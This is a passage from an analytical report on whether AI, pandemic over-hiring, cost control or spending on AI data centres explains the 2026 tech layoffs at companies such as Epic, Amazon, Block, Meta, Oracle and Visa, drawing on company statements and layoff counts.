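AI could also have hurt Epic indirectly, by raising console prices. Data centres and game consoles both need memory chips, so heavy buying by AI companies can make consoles more expensive to produce. If Sony and Microsoft pass that cost on to buyers, they sell fewer consoles, and Fortnite gets fewer new players. Sweeney complained about console sales and "tougher cost economics", but he didn't connect either to memory chips.

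The effect on engagement was probably small. Sweeney was comparing the current generation of consoles with the previous one, and the current one went on sale in 2020, well before the boom in AI data centres. Circana also found that people who already have a console were playing for fewer hours, which higher console prices don't explain. People without a console can play Fortnite on a PC or a phone.

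Higher memory prices are more likely to have affected Epic's running costs. Online games need servers, which also use memory, and Epic justified the V-Bucks change by citing the rising cost of running Fortnite. It gave no breakdown, so the increase could equally have come from wages or payments to creators. More expensive memory may have made Epic's losses somewhat worse, but it doesn't explain why players left.

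### Epic's turn to AI since the layoffs

For some months after March, Epic's statements about AI remained consistent with the memo. In May the company said it used AI for repetitive tasks and not to replace staff, according to Outlook Respawn's *Epic Games AI Strategy* (2026). In June Sweeney said coding assistants could save a programmer an hour of hunting for a bug, but that nobody expected a tool that makes a whole game from a prompt.

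In October Bloomberg reported a much bigger change, a move to "AI-first" development on Epic's shooter with Marvel and Star Wars characters. The game is the first from a partnership in which Disney invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Epic had planned to release it in March 2027 (Gamereactor, *Disney Shooter Team Reportedly Told to Stop Writing Code by Hand*, 2026) but has delayed it without giving a new date. Internal memos called for "no more hand-written code" and for art from "full AI workflows", according to Raisbeck's *Epic Games delays Disney project and pivots to "AI-first" game development* (2026). Developers were to direct tools such as Anthropic's Claude and check the results.

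On social media the same day, Sweeney confirmed a "huge pivot." He wrote that the aim was for everyone at Epic to build more and better things, not to do the same work with fewer people.

Epic's order to use AI on its Disney game probably does not explain the March layoffs. The game was late because Epic had underestimated the people and time it needed, according to TechSpot's *Epic Games' Disney shooter is going "AI first"* (2026). If AI had already been doing the work of the people who left in March, Epic should not have been so short of staff. The A.V. Club's *Epic Games tells employees to use AI to get Disney game done* reports that employees were "stunned" by the order, which suggests that the new way of working was fairly new to them.

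The A.V. Club suggests instead that Epic laid off people it turned out to need, which fits the order of events better. A spokesperson says in PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games reportedly developing a Disney extraction shooter* that in the spring Epic had already moved many developers onto projects close to release. A company that cut staff to save cash and then fell behind would have a strong reason to try AI. In that case, the layoffs helped cause the turn to AI, not the reverse. Managers may still have hoped in March that AI would soon fill the gaps, but no document or witness has shown that they did.

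Sweeney went further in a November interview with Takahashi (2026), *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney predicts AI revolution in gaming*. He predicted that AI would make developers up to ten times as productive, and that studios that refuse it may be unable to compete. A tenfold gain would make his claim about wanting more developers much harder to defend than it was with the tools of March, because Epic would have to find players for ten times as much work or would need fewer developers.

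Fortnite had begun to recover by June, after two strong seasons. On 6 December Epic released a large update with a first-person view (Takahashi, 2026, *Epic Games launches Fortnite Infinite*). If the recovery lasts and Epic has money again, its hiring will be a better test of the March memo's explanation for the job cuts than anything Sweeney has said about AI since.

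## The case that over-hiring and cost control explain most of the cuts

Lucid and Epic were spending more than they earned, but most of the tech jobs cut in 2026 were at profitable companies. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January, shortly after its quarterly profit rose nearly 40% to about $21 billion. Many economists and investors think that companies like Amazon hired too many people between 2020 and 2022 and are still undoing it, a process called the post-pandemic correction. They also say that shareholders now want profits more than growth, and that executives cite AI mostly because it makes the cuts look better.

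Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told Fortune (2026) that a chief executive who has mismanaged the past few years won't admit it to shareholders and will talk instead about a fast-changing world. She thought the weak job market had more to do with political shocks, the after-effects of the hiring surge and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises than with AI. But she was describing the whole US labour market, and she spoke in early February, three months before the year's heaviest month for tech cuts.

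When the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs and credited AI, an analyst at Financial Technology Partners blamed a business that had been "bloated for so long", according to Intelligibberish's *AI-Washing* (2026). Economists quoted in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI-washing' job cuts* suspected tariffs, over-hiring and the pursuit of profit. A more cautious policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says AI may explain some narrow layoffs and attributes others to over-hiring or to companies wanting cash for AI. None of these sources measured how many cuts each cause produced.

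### From the hiring boom to the layoffs

During the lockdowns people shopped, worked and entertained themselves online, and tech companies hired to keep up. Amazon at one point took on as many as 1,400 people a day. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, later said of that period, "We knew we might be overbuilding" (Fortune, 2022). Amazon accepted the risk because having too few warehouses and staff would have meant turning customers away. When the lockdowns ended, demand for tech products fell, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter all announced layoffs in 2022.

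Cheap borrowing had made the hiring easier to justify. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on engineers now to build a product that will bring in $1.3 million in five years. At a 2% annual interest rate, that income is worth about $1.18 million today, so the project looks profitable. At 7% it is worth only $0.93 million, and the company would do better to cancel the project and let the engineers go. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which most hurt projects with distant payoffs, and tech companies have many such projects.

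Investors changed their demands at about the same time. A company whose sales are growing by 30% a year can overstaff without much harm to its margins, because it will soon need the extra people. When growth slows, their salaries reduce its profit. Murad Salikhov, a partner at the investment firm Schwarzwald Capital, argues in TechRadar's *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story* that fintech companies now have to show discipline after years of "growth-at-all-costs".

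Job postings give this account some support. An economist at the job site Indeed told Fortune (2025) that postings for machine-learning engineers were still well above their pre-pandemic level but had fallen from their 2022 peak. Employers were hardly replacing those engineers with AI, so the fall looks like part of a wider hiring cycle. The data are from July 2025, though, so they can't show what happened in 2026.

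Interest rates explain the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than the increase in layoffs in 2026. The Federal Reserve began lowering its rate in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 it was below 4%. That was still much higher than in 2021, so a project that made sense only at near-zero rates would look bad. But borrowing was getting cheaper as tech layoffs began to rise again.

### The tax change on research salaries

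Some startup founders also blame a tax change for making engineers more expensive. US companies used to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they paid them. From 2022, under a provision of the 2017 tax law, they had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work abroad.

The new rule could create a tax bill for a company that had made no money. Under the old rule, a startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only 10% of the salaries in the first year, because the law treated the spending as starting halfway through the year. That left a taxable profit of $900,000 and a tax bill of $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. If the payroll stayed the same size, the effect would fade as deductions from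 earlier years built up to match current spending. The rule could hurt fast-growing startups with little cash the most.

In July 2025, Congress again let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, but they must still spread deductions for foreign research over fifteen years. The earlier loss of the immediate deduction may have added to the layoffs of 2022 to 2024. It can't explain why tech companies announced more US job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, because by 2026 American developers were cheaper to employ, after tax, than they had been for years.

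### How much of the hiring surge was left

Several large companies began 2026 with many of the workers they had added during the pandemic boom, or their replacements, still on the payroll, as we would expect if companies were still correcting for the boom that year.

| Company | 2019 | 2022 | Before the 2026 cuts | Share of 2019–2022 growth remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,541,000 | 1,570,000 | all |
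| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 | all |
| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 | 79,000 | about 80% |
| Block | 3,835 | 12,430 | about 10,000 | about 70% |
| Oracle | 136,000 | 143,000 | 162,000 | all, but growth was small |

Amazon's 2019 figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*, and its latest figure, for October 2025, comes from Tech Newsday's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in second round of layoffs in three months*. Block's first two figures come from Intelligibberish. Its third is the roughly 4,000 jobs it cut plus the just under 6,000 employees who remained according to TechRadar. The other figures are rounded from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's and Oracle's latest figures are for mid-2025.

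Block fits the over-hiring account best. It more than tripled its staff in three years, and its 2026 cut removed most of what remained of that growth. Microsoft fits poorly because it kept all of its net headcount growth, and Free Press Journal puts its 2026 cuts at only about 4,800 people, or 2% of its staff.

A large workforce isn't necessarily too large, however, because these companies also do far more business than they did in 2019. Meta's revenue per employee fell from about $1.6 million in 2019 to $1.3 million in 2022, when the company was plainly overstaffed by its own earlier standard. By 2025 the figure had risen to about $2.5 million, well above the 2019 level even after inflation. By this measure, Meta had eliminated its pandemic overstaffing before 2026, though it might still have had people it didn't need, since higher advertising revenue doesn't prove that everyone was busy.

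After the boom, Meta's staff fell to about 67,000 by the end of 2023, then grew by about 12,000 over the next two years. Its 10,400 job cuts in 2026 are close in size to that growth. Epic Games also rebuilt its staff after 2023 and then cut again. Both companies may have hired too many people, but much of that hiring came long after the pandemic.

The Amazon row is less informative than it looks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connects the layoffs to a workforce that doubled during the pandemic, but most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery, and the big cuts were to its roughly 350,000 office staff. Amazon cut 30,000 office jobs in October 2025 and January 2026, about 9% of the total. If the office staff had also doubled, from 175,000, those cuts would have undone about a sixth of the increase.

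Over-hiring explains very little at Oracle, which made more cuts than any other tech company in 2026. Its staff grew only 5% from 2019 to 2022, and much of the later increase came from buying Cerner, a maker of medical-records software, in June 2022. SocialTalent's *Tech's Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume* reports that Oracle ended its 2026 fiscal year with 21,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, and that the company wanted the cash for AI. Dell had no hiring surge left to correct either, since it had already shrunk from about 133,000 people in early 2023 to 108,000 in early 2025.

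Oracle and Dell together account for about 32,000 job cuts, a quarter of the Layoffs.fyi total at the start of September. Cost control may explain these cuts, but the pandemic hiring boom almost certainly doesn't.

### How Amazon has explained its cuts

Jassy had complained about bureaucracy well before the latest layoffs. In autumn 2024 he ordered each part of Amazon to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%. *Andy Jassy's shareholder letter highlights his quest to resurrect the startup* (Del Rey, 2025) describes this push for fewer layers as an attempt to make Amazon work like a startup again. In June 2025 Jassy gave staff a different reason to expect a smaller company, writing that AI would probably reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years (Fortune, 2025).

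Amazon combined the two ideas when it announced 14,000 cuts that October. In a public memo, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, said the company was removing layers and moving resources to its biggest bets. She also said Amazon had to be leaner to move quickly because AI was the most transformative technology since the internet, but she didn't describe AI as doing anyone's job.

Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and not really AI-driven either, "not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture, explaining that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with many more people and layers (Axios, *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025). His explanation supports the over-hiring account but not the cost-control one. However, his denial of a financial motive is hard to take at face value because he has cut costs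 aggressively since 2021.

In her January 2026 letter about the next 16,000 cuts, Galetti again blamed layers and bureaucracy and didn't mention AI, as CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* points out. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) presents the two rounds as one reduction after a pandemic hiring spike, and Amazon has said that it over-hired in those years.

Removing management layers can account for only part of a reduction that big. If each Amazon manager led six people on average, which is a guess, the 350,000 corporate staff included 50,000 managers. Amazon could then have met Jassy's 15% target by removing about 6,500 of them and nobody else, and he wanted it met by spring 2025, before either large round. Amazon may have gone much further than the target, but most of the 30,000 people who lost their jobs were probably not surplus managers. Some worked in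 areas Amazon wanted to shrink, including devices and parts of retail.

Jassy has since talked much more about AI. His shareholder letter in April 2026 still described the cuts as flattening the organisation. But according to *What Andy Jassy's shareholder letter tells us about his vision*, it also described six engineers who rebuilt a core part of Amazon's AI service in 76 days, a job that would typically have taken 40 people a year. According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview in October, he repeated the example there and predicted that large companies would employ fewer and fewer people in traditional roles.

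These statements are consistent with what he said about culture in 2025, because he had limited that denial to the present, but they make the denial less useful as evidence about the later cuts. An executive who expects AI to shrink the office workforce might remove layers sooner, or remove more of them, without thinking of the decision as AI-driven.

After cutting several hundred more jobs in December, mainly in its retail business and human resources, Amazon again said it was undoing bureaucracy from the pandemic hiring boom, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026). But *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 interns and junior staff in 2026. It would have little reason to hire them if it had too many people in general or if AI had taken over junior work. The plan makes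 more sense if Amazon had too many senior or mid-level staff, or had them in the wrong places.

### Why correct the boom four years later?

The main objection to the over-hiring account is that the boom ended in 2022 and companies began cutting staff almost at once. Amazon alone cut 27,000 jobs in 2023. Layoffs.fyi counted more than 260,000 tech job cuts worldwide that year and fewer in each of the next two, as one would expect if companies were running out of surplus staff. In 2026 the count rose again. Something must have changed to cause the increase, because the hiring decisions of 2021 were no more mistaken in 2026 than in 2025.

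Axios replied to a version of this objection in October 2025, arguing that tech still had a surprising amount of "hiring hangover" and that the correction had been moving slowly since 2023. It may have taken so long partly because fewer people were quitting. During the boom, software engineers changed jobs often. If 12% of a company's staff quit each year and it doesn't replace them, it can shrink from 10,000 employees to 9,000 in ten months without laying anyone off. If only 4% quit, that takes two and a half years. The share of all US workers who quit in a given month fell from about 3% in early 2022 to about 2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

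Low turnover helps explain why companies used layoffs and why they still had surplus staff years after the boom. It explains less of the rise in layoffs from 2025 to 2026, because few people were quitting in 2025 either.

Companies may also prefer to correct in small steps. They rarely know in advance which jobs they can do without, so they cut some, see what problems follow and cut again. Amazon's later rounds seem to fit this pattern. In July it cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the unit that builds its large AI models. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was sharpening its focus. In October it cut hundreds of retail jobs in customer service, support for outside sellers and engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Later that month it cut about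 250 more in devices. *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (Human Resources Director, 2026) puts the December round at fewer than 1,000.

Amazon made few of its cuts in small steps, though. Layoffs.fyi had recorded 17,267 job cuts at the company by September, and about 16,000 of them came in the January round. Galetti anticipated the worry that large cuts every few months would become a "new rhythm" (quoted in ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*) and said this wasn't the plan, though teams would keep making adjustments. Block's cut was deeper, at about 40% of its staff at once. If these companies had surplus staff, they kept them for years and then cut many of them suddenly.

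Over-hiring can still be a necessary cause of such a cut. If Block had never grown to 12,430 people, it couldn't have laid off 4,000 and carried on with almost 6,000. Extra staff make a large cut possible, but something else has to prompt it. Cost control doesn't explain the timing either, because nearly every layoff saves money, and a company that made $21 billion in a quarter had no urgent need to cut costs.

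Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a version of the cost-control argument in which companies became stricter about their older businesses because they preferred to spend on AI. SocialTalent quotes him as saying that employment in AI is growing rapidly and that "what tech companies are trimming is everything else". Amazon, for example, expected to put $220 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, much of it for AI. Moretti's explanation fits Oracle and Meta better than pandemic over-hiring does, but it also makes AI one of the causes.

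## The case that AI caused the cuts

Over-hiring left many companies with people to cut, but it doesn't explain why tech layoffs rose in 2026. AI could explain the rise in two ways. Coding tools improved quickly from late 2025, so managers could expect smaller teams to do the same work. Tech companies were also spending far more on data centres and chips, and some cut payroll to help pay for them. Economists at Goldman Sachs put worldwide AI-related capital expenditure at more than $1 trillion for 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

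### Four companies that credited AI

Block, Atlassian, Snap and Visa all said AI played a part in their 2026 layoffs. Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App, Atlassian sells project management software, and Snap runs the messaging app Snapchat.

| Company | Announced | Jobs cut | Share of staff | The company's account of AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 26 February | over 4,000 | about 40% | Small teams with AI tools can do more |
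| Atlassian | 11 March | about 1,600 | 10% | AI changes the skills and number of roles needed |
| Snap | 15 April | about 1,000 | 16% | AI reduces repetitive work |
| Visa | 28 July | about 2,600 | 7% | AI is changing how work gets done |

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, made the strongest claim. He wrote in a letter to shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's own tools "can do more and do it better" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year (Fortune, 2026). Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026).

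The company's forecast is consistent with Dorsey's claim. Block expected a gross profit of $12.2 billion in 2026, or about $2 million per employee with its remaining staff of 6,000. With 10,000 employees, the same profit would have been about $1.2 million per employee.

AI may still not account for all 4,000 job cuts. Less than three weeks earlier, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a much smaller reduction. If Block would have stopped at 10% without AI, then about 3,000 of the cuts happened because of AI. Dorsey also admitted on social media that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, though he said it had corrected the mistake in 2024.

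Business trouble can't explain Visa's cuts. NUS BizBeat's *The Visa story is not about layoffs but about two revolutions* notes that the company announced them the same week it reported its strongest quarter on record, with revenue up 14%. Pandemic hiring doesn't explain them well either. Visa had about 26,500 employees in September 2022. The 2,600 jobs it cut were 7% of its workforce, which implies about 37,000 employees in July 2026, so it added more people after the boom than during it.

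Most of the jobs cut at Visa were in technology and product teams, according to Fox Business' *Visa slashes thousands of jobs in efficiency push*, and coding tools would matter most there. The Daily Upside's *Visa Lays Off 7% of Workforce, Charging AI With Some Tasks* reports a charge of $563 million for the cuts. That is about $217,000 a job, a lot to pay if managers thought they would soon need the same people again. Glenbrook's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push* summarises a CNBC report in which a person with direct knowledge called AI a significant factor but not the only one.

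Atlassian's account is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't affect the number of roles the company needed, according to Business Chief's *Atlassian's CEO Announces 1,600 Job Cuts Amid AI Growth*. Ekpotu's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that he also said the cuts would "self-fund" more investment in AI and in sales to large companies. Yet five months earlier he had said on a podcast that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. More than 900 of the 1,600 lost jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026).

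Atlassian's share price had fallen since the podcast. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports that the shares had lost more than half their value since January, in a sell-off across the software industry. Investors feared that customers would use AI to do without much of the software they rent. If that fear pushed Atlassian to cut costs, AI contributed to the layoffs even if it hadn't yet made any of the company's engineers more productive.

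Snap was the most specific about AI's role in its work. Chief executive Evan Spiegel told staff that AI would reduce repetitive work and help small teams move faster, and the company said in a regulatory filing that AI generated at least 65% of its new code. Snap also had financial reasons to cut. TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) mentions growing competition and a push for profitability, and Snap had never made an annual profit. It expected to lower its yearly costs by more than $500 million, according to TheWrap's *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees* (2026).

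Snap also closed more than 300 job openings, which layoff trackers don't count. If AI lets a company leave positions unfilled, the trackers will understate AI's effect on jobs.

*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan should name the work AI changes. Snap comes closest to doing this. Block made by far the deepest cut, but Dorsey's argument was about small teams in general, so it is much harder to check than Snap's.

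### What AI can do in software and support jobs

By 2026 a programmer could describe a bug or a new feature to a coding agent, which would find the relevant files, change them, run the tests and try again if they failed. The programmer still had to decide what to build, check the result and deal with colleagues and customers.

This is why AI writing 65% of Snap's code doesn't mean Snap needs 65% fewer engineers. Suppose its engineers used to spend a third of their week writing code, and that specifying and checking AI-written code takes a third as long as writing it. Snap then saves two thirds of the time its engineers spent on 65% of their coding, or about 14% of their week. That is close to the 16% of staff it laid off. The two assumptions are guesses, and not everyone who left was an engineer, but a cut of Snap's size is plausible with the tools it had. A cut of Block's size would need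 much larger time savings in most departments, not just engineering.

Customer support is a more direct example of replacement, because a chatbot can handle a whole conversation without a person. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, with some of the displaced workers moving to other jobs. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists also see AI holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some tech jobs.

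The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. A year later, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had hurt quality. Klarna began recruiting people for support again but kept the assistant for routine questions.

The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) describes AI's disruption of the labour market as real in specific areas but often overstated in scale. That was a reasonable summary in March, but coding tools have improved since then, so it may be too cautious for the end of the year.

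There is little public evidence on how Block, Atlassian, Snap and Visa have done since their cuts, or whether they have hired people back. Good results alone wouldn't prove that AI had replaced anyone, because an overstaffed company could also lay people off and produce as much as before. Stronger evidence would be a support team that handles as many complaints as before with half the people, because a chatbot answers half of the complaints. Rehiring for the same jobs would be evidence against AI having replaced those workers.

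### The monthly count of AI-attributed cuts

In 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking AI as a separate reason for job cuts. The table shows the cuts for which US-based employers in all industries cited AI, alongside tech cuts announced for any reason.

| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Tech cuts, all reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 7,624 | 33,330 (with February) |
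| February | 4,680 | counted with January |
| March | 15,341 | 18,720 |
| April | 21,490 | 33,361 |
| May | 38,579 | 38,242 |
| June | 14,029 | 15,503 |
| July | 10,970 | 9,867 |
| August | 3,462 | 6,103 |
| September | 3,961 | 10,799 |
| October | 1,265 | 5,576 |
| November | 20,992 | 6,949 |

Most of the figures are taken from the firm's monthly reports or calculated by subtracting one running total from the next. The May figures are from Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026), and the August figures are from Taborda's *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026). September's tech total is from 李's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (2026). October's AI figure is from Lichtenberg, who notes that Goldman's own tally for that month was also about 1,200.

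Cuts attributed to AI fell 97% from May to October, while AI tools improved. The monthly count therefore can't measure how much work AI can do.

Part of the swing comes from a few very large announcements. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January were more than twice the month's AI total for all industries, so Challenger can't have attributed most of them to AI. If Amazon had blamed AI instead of bureaucracy, January's AI total could have been about 23,600, the second highest of the year, though the layoffs themselves would have been the same.

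AI-attributed cuts rose and fell with tech cuts from March to July, but the connection then weakened. Tech companies announced 22,478 cuts from August through October, while employers in all industries cited AI for only 8,688. So at least 13,790 of those tech cuts had another stated reason, or none.

Most of the companies that wanted to reorganise around AI may have done so by the summer. Employers may also have given a different reason for similar decisions. Challenger, Gray & Christmas acknowledged in its July report that it is often unclear what counts as an AI-related cut, according to Fox Business' *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says*.

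Even if AI is replacing workers steadily, the way companies time layoffs can partly explain the swings. Suppose a company needs 1% fewer people each month because of AI. It probably won't hold twelve small layoffs, and may instead wait a year and cut 12% of its staff at once. But if thousands of companies did this independently, their announcements would fall in different months and the total would be fairly smooth. A swing as big as the one in 2026 means a few employers dominate the count or many act at the same time, for example because they watch each other or set budgets in the same season.

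The yearly total is more informative than any single month. AI-attributed cuts reached 142,393 by the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That was about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. AI-attributed cuts rose by nearly 88,000, while tech cuts rose by about 25,000. At the least, far more employers were willing to connect their layoffs to AI than a year before.

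### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

Most of the job cuts attributed to AI in November were outside tech. Even if every tech cut that month was attributed to AI, at least 14,043 of the 20,992 must have been in other industries. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger said consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too and "tying AI and automation to long-term plans".

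中财网 names two of these companies. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to make its product-supply cuts. The insurer Allstate is running an AI efficiency programme and plans to reduce its staff. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

Procter & Gamble alone may account for most of November's AI-attributed cuts. Blumenfeld reports that consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts and that Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If the company's plan accounts for 14,000 of them, it would make up two thirds of the month's AI total. The plan runs to 2030, so that would mean about 3,500 jobs a year.

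"Automation" in a factory or warehouse can also mean robots and conveyor systems that depend little on recent AI. Procter & Gamble's cuts haven't always been attributed to AI, either. In August, Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics maker Estée Lauder drove 10,057 job cuts in consumer goods, Taborda reports, but employers across all industries attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI that month.

The November announcements still support the replacement argument. Consumer goods and insurance had no hiring boom like tech's to correct, and companies in those industries aren't building huge data centres. If they are cutting jobs because of AI, the main reason must be that they expect it to do some of the work. By April, chemical companies were already giving AI as the main reason for their cuts, though Andy Challenger said foreign competition also played a part, according to Blumenfeld.

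But these announcements reveal little about the tech layoffs. Most of those layoffs came months earlier, when the biggest tech companies were starting to spend much more on AI.

### Laying off staff to pay for AI

In January 2026 Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, mostly for AI, up from about $72 billion in 2025. The midpoint, $125 billion, is slightly more than the roughly $116 billion in cash that Meta's whole business generated in 2025. Meta had been able to pay for almost anything it wanted, but now it had to look for savings, and its largest round of layoffs in 2026 removed about 8,000 people.

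Those layoffs could pay for only a small part of the budget, assuming each job cost Meta $400,000 a year, roughly what it pays its median employee.

- Cutting 8,000 jobs saves 8,000 × $400,000, or $3.2 billion a year.
- That is 2.6% of a $125 billion budget, enough for about nine days of spending.
- It is 6% of the $53 billion increase over 2025.
- To cover the whole increase, Meta would have to cut about 132,000 jobs, and it had only about 79,000 employees.

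In 2026 itself the layoffs save less than this, because Meta paid the workers for part of the year and owes them severance.

The comparison slightly understates the funding argument, because Meta buys a chip once but pays a salary every year. If the equipment lasts six years on average, the layoffs save $19.2 billion over its lifetime, or 15% of what it cost. Meta also spreads the cost of equipment over several years when it calculates its profit, so the annual saving of $3.2 billion offsets more than 2.6% of the reduction in each year's profit. An executive who wants to reassure shareholders about profits therefore has a reason to cut payroll, even though the savings fall far short of paying for the data centres.

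The funding argument is stronger for Oracle, which had much less cash to spare. Its operations generated about $21 billion in cash in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. It planned about $50 billion of capital expenditure for the following year, largely for data centres that it rents to AI companies, and had to borrow heavily. By the end of that year it had 21,000 fewer employees.

In January 2026 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 Oracle jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion a year. Even $8 billion, which is 16% of the $50 billion budget, may be too high, because it works out to about $400,000 a job and many of Oracle's employees work in countries with lower pay. At $150,000 a job, the 21,000 cuts would save about $3.2 billion, or 6% of the budget. Either amount would help Oracle, which was already borrowing to build.

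The timing of the layoffs also fits this explanation fairly well. Large companies usually set their spending plans around the start of their financial year. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January, Oracle began layoffs in March, and Meta made a large round of cuts in the spring. Budget decisions could cause cuts to cluster like this, whereas if AI were gradually replacing workers, the cuts should have continued through the autumn. But AI spending stayed high after the summer, so companies must have found the savings they wanted or borrowed instead. If the budget explanation is right, tech companies that raise their AI spending again for 2027 should announce more large cuts early that year.

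### Do cuts made to pay for AI count as caused by AI?

Suppose Meta lays off a recruiter and uses the money to buy AI chips. No AI system takes over the recruiting, and Meta hires fewer people. If layoffs like this count as caused by AI, AI's role in the 2026 cuts looks larger, because companies may have made more of the cuts to pay for AI than to replace workers with it.

The argument for counting the recruiter's layoff as caused by AI is that AI passes the but-for test. Without AI worth investing in, Meta would not have planned to spend $125 billion in a year and would have had less reason to lay off the recruiter. Andy Challenger's remark that the money for these jobs is going to AI relies on the same reasoning. In June, according to Blumenfeld, he described tech companies as both automating roles and moving money, without trying to separate the two. The distinction may not matter much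 to the recruiter, who has lost the same salary either way.

The counterargument is that managers chose where to find the money. Meta's dividend costs about $5 billion a year, more than the 8,000 jobs did. Meta could have suspended the dividend, borrowed, or built slightly fewer data centres. NUS BizBeat makes this argument about Visa, which it describes as a healthy company reallocating its money rather than one that AI is displacing. Visa plans to reinvest in areas such as cross-border payments and services for wealthy customers, but receiving the money does not make those areas the cause of the layoffs.

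Meta's own history strengthens the objection. It laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023 while spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Few people said that virtual reality had taken those jobs. People instead blamed over-hiring, falling advertising sales and an expensive bet by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

But the decision to protect the dividend can be a cause of the layoffs without ruling out AI, just as the payroll-software company's lost customer can. By the same test, spending on virtual reality probably caused some of Meta's earlier layoffs.

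Cuts made to fund AI should therefore count as caused by AI investment when the company would have kept the jobs without that spending. This seems likely for many of Oracle's cuts, because the company was short of cash and had no pandemic hiring surge to correct. It is less certain for Meta, which had added about 12,000 people since the end of 2023 and might have laid off some of them anyway.

The layoffs at Oracle and Meta shouldn't count as evidence that AI can do the work. If AI investment collapsed, both companies would have more money for staff and would still need the work done, so they might rehire some of the people they laid off, unless the collapse also hurt their sales. Salesforce would have no such reason to rehire its support agents, because its chatbots would still be answering customers' questions.

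## Whether companies' stated reasons can be believed

Visa attributed its layoffs to AI, while Epic Games said its own had nothing to do with AI. People who think over-hiring explains most of the 2026 cuts tend to dismiss statements like Visa's as AI washing, while those who blame AI suspect that many employers are hiding its role. The disagreement matters because counts of AI-attributed cuts rely mostly on what employers say.

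In January 2026 economists at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as "a good news story" instead of admitting to past over-hiring, according to Fortune. They also noted that employers had attributed only 4.5% of US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. That low share also limits how much AI washing there can have been, since more than 95% of the cuts had another stated reason or none. By November 2026 AI's share for the year was 21%, so exaggeration could have affected a much larger proportion of the cuts.

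The Fortune commentary *The AI efficiency illusion* (2025) argues that employers were hiding AI cuts among the 128,000 they attributed to restructuring. It cites unnamed experts who put the true number of AI cuts above 150,000, while employers acknowledged roughly 55,000. If all the hidden cuts were in the restructuring category, AI would have to account for about three quarters of that category. That seems far too high, because restructuring also covers merged departments and abandoned products.

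### Why a company might credit AI

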